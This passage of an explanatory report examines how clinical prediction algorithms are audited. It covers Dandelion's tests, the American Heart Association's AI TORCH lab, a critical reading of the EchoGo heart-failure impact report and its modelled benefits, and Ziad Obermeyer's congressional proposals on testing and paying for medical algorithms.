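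Suppose two groups each have 200 seriously ill patients, but group B gets less care, so its patients cost less to treat. The developer's label is "high cost". In group A, 160 of the ill patients are high-cost, but in group B only 100 are. No healthy patients are high-cost. The algorithm flags 80 percent of the high-cost patients in each group and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
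| Seriously ill patients | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients with high costs | 160 | 100 |
| Patients flagged | 128 | 80 |
| Sensitivity for high cost | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity for serious illness | 64% | 40% |

An audit that uses the developer's label finds no gap. Scored against illness, the same predictions have a gap of 24 points.

The labels on Dandelion's menu are medical, so an ECG audit is unlikely to repeat the mistake with cost. But medical labels can have a subtler form of the same fault. A record shows heart failure only if a doctor has looked for it and found it. If rural patients see fewer specialists, more of them will have undiagnosed heart failure, and the audit will count correct warnings about those patients as false alarms. A cardiologist's reading can also miss signs of disease, which is why Nightingale links its images to outcomes.

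The two founders wrote about this problem in a 2021 paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, which the service's web page lists. Dandelion could catch more of these faults by scoring each algorithm against a second label that the developer did not choose. Emergency admission for heart failure, for example, could serve as that label because it depends less on whether a doctor had looked for the disease beforehand.

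## Paid assessments with the American Heart Association, and the policy Obermeyer draws from them

Dandelion also tests algorithms for paying customers. In October 2025 the American Heart Association, a charity that funds research and writes treatment guidelines for heart disease and stroke, launched an AI Assessment Lab that uses Dandelion's records. The association had held two webinars on the lab that summer and had begun looking for early customers. It has since renamed the lab AI TORCH, for Testing Outcomes and Research in Clinical Healthcare.

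### How the lab works

Developers pay for the review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*. Before or after FDA clearance, they can submit algorithms that predict heart disease or related conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Dandelion runs each algorithm on its records, and an expert panel reviews the results and adds clinical recommendations.

The lab produces two reports. The technical report measures how well the algorithm predicts, much as the free audit did. The impact report estimates what a hospital would gain by using the algorithm, in patients' health and in money. Dandelion bases the estimate on how often the algorithm is right and what the condition costs.

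Dandelion can also tailor both to a hospital that the developer hopes to sell to. It picks patients from its own records who resemble that hospital's patients and tests the algorithm on this proxy data set. The Association hopes this will help small hospitals that can't run their own tests.

A proxy data set is still a weaker test than local validation, which uses the hospital's own records. Dandelion can match patients' ages or incomes, but an algorithm may fail for other reasons. A proxy group drawn from hospitals with modern ECG machines, for example, would not have revealed that the algorithm failed on one community hospital's old ones.

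The partners planned to start monitoring algorithms in hospitals in 2026, after more of them had come into use. There is no public sign that they have begun. The American Heart Association does not mention monitoring on its AI TORCH page or in its technology centre's annual report, the *Impact Report* (2026), but the report leaves out the lab altogether, so that omission means little.

### The larger plan that stalled

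Many hospitals use algorithms they have not tested themselves. The American Heart Association (2025) cites a survey in which only 61 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had validated it on local data before using it, and fewer than half had tested it for bias. Practice varied most among smaller, rural and non-academic hospitals.

The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems, technology companies and others, had a much larger plan to fill this gap. Its leaders proposed a national network of testing laboratories in late 2023. They expected the network to have about 30 laboratories, and the coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, promised a public registry of report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

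The Biden administration supported the idea, but the coalition never built the network. At a meeting in October 2024, its members were still discussing who would pay for the tests and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Critics, including a venture capital firm, feared that large members such as Microsoft and Mayo Clinic would control which start-ups reached the market. The coalition dropped the plan in early 2025. One partnership opened that May to test heart failure algorithms on records from two medical schools, but it could not offer local validation either, Fierce Healthcare reported in *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

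The Heart Association's lab avoids some of these difficulties because it covers fewer diseases, has one supplier of data, and charges the developers. But charging them creates its own conflict of interest, and the lab has no public registry. Anderson also told Fierce Healthcare that his coalition had expected hospitals to care most about testing before they bought an algorithm, but that they cared more about monitoring afterwards. If he is right, the testing that the Heart Association and Dandelion have launched so far matters less to hospitals than monitoring would.

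### The EchoGo report: what Dandelion measured

The lab's work is easiest to judge from its pilot impact report on EchoGo Heart Failure, an algorithm from the British company Ultromics. EchoGo is designed to detect HFpEF, a type of heart failure in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat but does not fill properly. Doctors often miss it because the symptoms are vague and the pumping looks normal. EchoGo uses one short video clip from an echocardiogram to classify a patient as having HFpEF or not having it, or it reports that the result is uncertain. The FDA cleared it in 2022.

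Dandelion produced the American Heart Association's *Ultromics EchoGo Heart Failure Impact Analysis Report* (2026) in March, and Ultromics announced the results on 22 July (Hodson, 2026). According to Ultromics, EchoGo could have identified patients 263 days earlier than standard care, a figure based on dates in past records. Ultromics also gave modelled estimates that, over five years, EchoGo could have saved 477 lives and avoided 406 hospital admissions per 10,000 patients.

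Dandelion ran EchoGo on old echocardiograms and sorted patients who appeared to have HFpEF into two groups. Doctors had recognised the disease within 90 days of the echocardiogram in the early group, but not in the late group, whose scans EchoGo flagged. Dandelion calculates that doctors could have caught the disease in the late group an average of 263 days sooner if they had seen EchoGo's result at the time.

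The figure therefore applies only to HFpEF patients whom doctors diagnosed late and EchoGo flagged. It also holds only if doctors would have trusted the result and confirmed the disease straight away.

Dandelion also found that the early group started recommended heart failure drugs sooner and used them more. But starting such a drug within 90 days was one of the criteria for early recognition, so at least part of this difference came from how the group was defined.

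### The EchoGo report: what Dandelion modelled

To estimate EchoGo's effect on lives and admissions, Dandelion simulated patients with HFpEF over five years, in 30-day steps, with and without EchoGo. The two simulations differed mainly in the share of patients found early. Dandelion used a sensitivity of 84.4 percent for EchoGo, from its own analysis, and 34 percent for standard care, from a paper published in 2017. At those rates, EchoGo would find 5,040 more patients early in a group of 10,000.

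The simulation also needed to know how often patients in each group use hospitals. The report gives these rates in its section on hospital budgets:

| | Found early with EchoGo | Found early in standard care | Found late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per year | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Hospital admissions per year | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Readmissions per admission | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.153 |

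Patients found late made more emergency visits but had slightly fewer admissions than patients found early in standard care. If these figures were taken at face value, finding more patients early would increase admissions. Dandelion acknowledges that the early group was already sicker. It therefore assumed that EchoGo would catch some patients before they became ill enough to need a hospital, which appears to be why their rate is 0.44 rather than 0.48.

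This assumption accounts for the whole reduction in admissions. With standard care, the average patient has 0.34 × 0.48 + 0.66 × 0.43 = 0.447 admissions a year. With EchoGo, the average is 0.844 × 0.44 + 0.156 × 0.43 = 0.438. Over five years, that is about 430 fewer admissions per 10,000 patients, which is close to the 406 that Ultromics announced, although this calculation ignores deaths. If patients found by EchoGo had the same rate of 0.48 as others found early, the same calculation would give about 1,260 *more* admissions. Dandelion's assumption is plausible, since early diagnosis is meant to allow treatment before people deteriorate, but it is also the main thing a hospital would want the study to prove.

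The estimate of 477 lives saved also depends on the model. It amounts to one life saved for about every 11 of the 5,040 extra patients found early. That would be a large benefit, but nobody has observed it. Death rates were an input to the model, and no patient in the records received treatment because of EchoGo.

The financial results have a similar weakness. Dandelion projects that a health system performing 70,000 echocardiograms a year would gain $1.9 million over five years. About 46,000 of those scans would be of patients without known heart failure, and Dandelion assumes that 18 percent of these patients have HFpEF. At the reported sensitivity (84.4 percent) and specificity (81 percent), EchoGo would correctly flag about 7,000 patients a year and wrongly flag about 7,200. But elsewhere the report gives 18 percent as the share of patients with diastolic dysfunction, in which the heart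 relaxes or fills abnormally. Many people with this problem don't have heart failure, so the true share of false alarms could be higher.

Dandelion left false alarms out of its calculation of costs for insurers and acknowledges that this may exaggerate the benefit. Hospitals can profit from a false alarm because insurers pay for positive outpatient results. Dandelion assumes a margin of $76 on each.

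Even with false alarms left out, EchoGo was cost-effective in only 66 percent of 5,000 simulations, at a threshold of $150,000 per year of healthy life. Ultromics did not mention this in its announcement, where it promised a "strong economic return".

### How EchoGo did in other tests

The modelled benefits depend on EchoGo's high sensitivity, and other researchers have measured it differently. In *External validation of artificial intelligence for detection of heart failure* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Akerman, Al-Roub and colleagues tested an updated version on 240 patients with HFpEF at a Boston hospital and 256 patients of similar age and sex without heart failure. EchoGo's AUC was 0.798, almost the same as the 0.788 of H2FPEF, a simple clinical score based on facts such as age, weight and heart rhythm. EchoGo overestimated risk. Its main advantage was that it left only 15 percent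 of patients unclassified, compared with 62 percent for the score.

Sachar, Latz and colleagues (2026) tested EchoGo against a stricter label in *Invasive haemodynamic validation of an artificial intelligence echocardiographic tool*. They studied patients at the University of Chicago whose doctors had measured pressures in the heart with a catheter, the most reliable way to diagnose HFpEF. Among 28 patients with measurements at rest and during exercise, 20 had the disease, and EchoGo found six.

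| Test | How the testers decided who had HFpEF | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandelion's analysis | Medical records and H2FPEF score | 84.4% | 81% |
| Akerman and colleagues, excluding uncertain results | Review of patients' charts | 86.6% | 58.5% |
| Sachar and colleagues, patients with exercise tests | Pressure measured by catheter | 30% | 88% |

The Boston result supports Dandelion's sensitivity figure but suggests many more false alarms. Some of the difference may come from the comparison patients, who often had other heart problems that resemble HFpEF. EchoGo would probably make fewer mistakes among typical echocardiogram patients.

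The Chicago study is very small, and its patients came from a specialist group in which most people had the disease. The 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 12 to 54 percent, but even the top of that range is well below 84.4 percent. At a sensitivity of 30 percent, EchoGo would find no more patients than standard care, which Dandelion assumed would find 34 percent.

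Dandelion's label may also have made the algorithm look more accurate than it was. When a patient's records did not show HFpEF, Dandelion used the H2FPEF score to look for it, but apparently only if EchoGo had flagged the patient. Suppose 100 patients have the disease in their records, another 100 have it undiagnosed, and EchoGo flags 80 in each group. Its true sensitivity is 80 percent. But if Dandelion never looks for the disease in the 20 undiagnosed patients EchoGo missed, the measured sensitivity is 160 out of 180, or 89 percent. Dandelion describes both the score and the diagnosis codes as imperfect proxies.

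Several parties had an interest in a good result. Developers pay the lab, although the amount Ultromics paid for this pilot is not public. The Heart Association's venture fund has invested in Ultromics. Ultromics disclosed the investment and said that the lab operates independently of the fund. Ultromics staff co-wrote the Boston and Chicago papers too, so a company's involvement does not always produce a favourable figure.

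The Association states in the report that the document is not an "endorsement, certification, validation, or regulatory approval", but Ultromics' chief commercial officer called the lab's work "clinically meaningful validation" in the announcement. A hospital that reads only the announcement could easily think the Association vouches for the product.

### What Obermeyer asked Congress for

Obermeyer presented the partnership with the Heart Association as a model when he testified to two House subcommittees on 10 December 2025. His written statement, *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (2025), argues that AI can both improve care and cut costs by helping doctors give existing treatments to the right patients, and it asks for changes in three areas.

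Obermeyer wants health data to be easier to use. Companies now hire experts to de-identify images and notes because it is unclear how such data can meet the simpler Safe Harbor standard. He asks the health department to name fast, reliable methods that would meet it. He also wants regulators to stop electronic records vendors from restricting access, and federal agencies to release health data within days. His own data on sudden cardiac death took ten years to assemble, and he eventually did the work in Sweden.

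Obermeyer wants the FDA to concentrate on whether an algorithm predicts what its developer claims, and to test this on data that represent the whole population and that the algorithm has not seen. He says the present process costs nearly $1 million and can take years, yet many cleared products are based on small data sets from a single site. He would prefer that Congress exempt predictive algorithms from the rules for medical devices if they met standards for performance and safety. The FDA could run the tests itself or work with professional societies, and he cites Dandelion's work with the Heart Association as an example.

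Finally, he wants Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to pay for algorithms according to the value they create. Medicare would set up billing codes open to any vendor and publish what evidence is needed to qualify.

Obermeyer had already said much of this in his testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), where he called for tests on independent data and payment based on value. But the testimony focused mainly on bias. He warned that AI might do more harm than good, recounted the 2019 study, and asked public programmes to check accuracy in protected groups. He also said that a developer whose algorithm predicts costs should not be able to claim it predicts health needs.

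In his December 2025 House testimony, Obermeyer devoted one sentence to bias and no longer asked for results by group. He gave much more space to the burden of regulation and linked his proposals to President Trump's AI Action Plan. The audience may explain some of the change, since the hearing was about costs and the chairman opened it by criticising regulation under the previous administration. Obermeyer also described Dandelion's paid partnership in the main text, whereas in 2024 he had mentioned its free testing service in a footnote.

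The later version drops two useful protections. An algorithm could pass on its average performance while doing badly in one group, and the biased algorithm from the 2019 study would have passed because it did predict costs. Obermeyer told the House that AI is "quite easy to regulate" because its predictions can be checked against data. That seems too optimistic, since EchoGo's sensitivity ranges from 30 to 87 percent depending on the patients and the label.

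### Private results and commercial interest

Obermeyer credits public benchmarks, such as the image-recognition test ImageNet, with keeping AI developers honest. Anyone can see how competing models score on them. Dandelion's free audits were confidential, and the Heart Association's lab has not adopted this public approach either. Its EchoGo report is marked as Ultromics' confidential property, and nobody may circulate it without the company's consent.

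Ultromics published the report, including its methods and limitations, so outsiders can check it. But a developer with a poor result could keep it private. Dandelion could publish every algorithm's score without releasing patient records, though fewer developers might then pay for a test.

Obermeyer's proposals would also help Dandelion, in which he has disclosed a substantial stake. Simpler de-identification would cut its costs, tests on new data would increase demand for records like its own, and Medicare payments would attract more developers. He told the House subcommittees that he had co-founded the company, but did not mention his equity in the written statement. But simpler rules would help Dandelion's rivals too, and the FDA could do the testing without Dandelion.

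Obermeyer's payment proposal has a more basic problem. He suggests that an algorithm could qualify for payment by reaching a set level of predictive performance, but he accepts that only a randomised trial can show an effect on patients' health. Without such a trial, Medicare would have to estimate an algorithm's value from models like the one that produced the figure of 477 lives for EchoGo.

Medicare already pays hospitals an average of $316 for an outpatient EchoGo result. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction*, found no prospective studies of how this kind of tool affects patients. Medicare could pay for such algorithms temporarily during a trial, but Obermeyer does not propose this.
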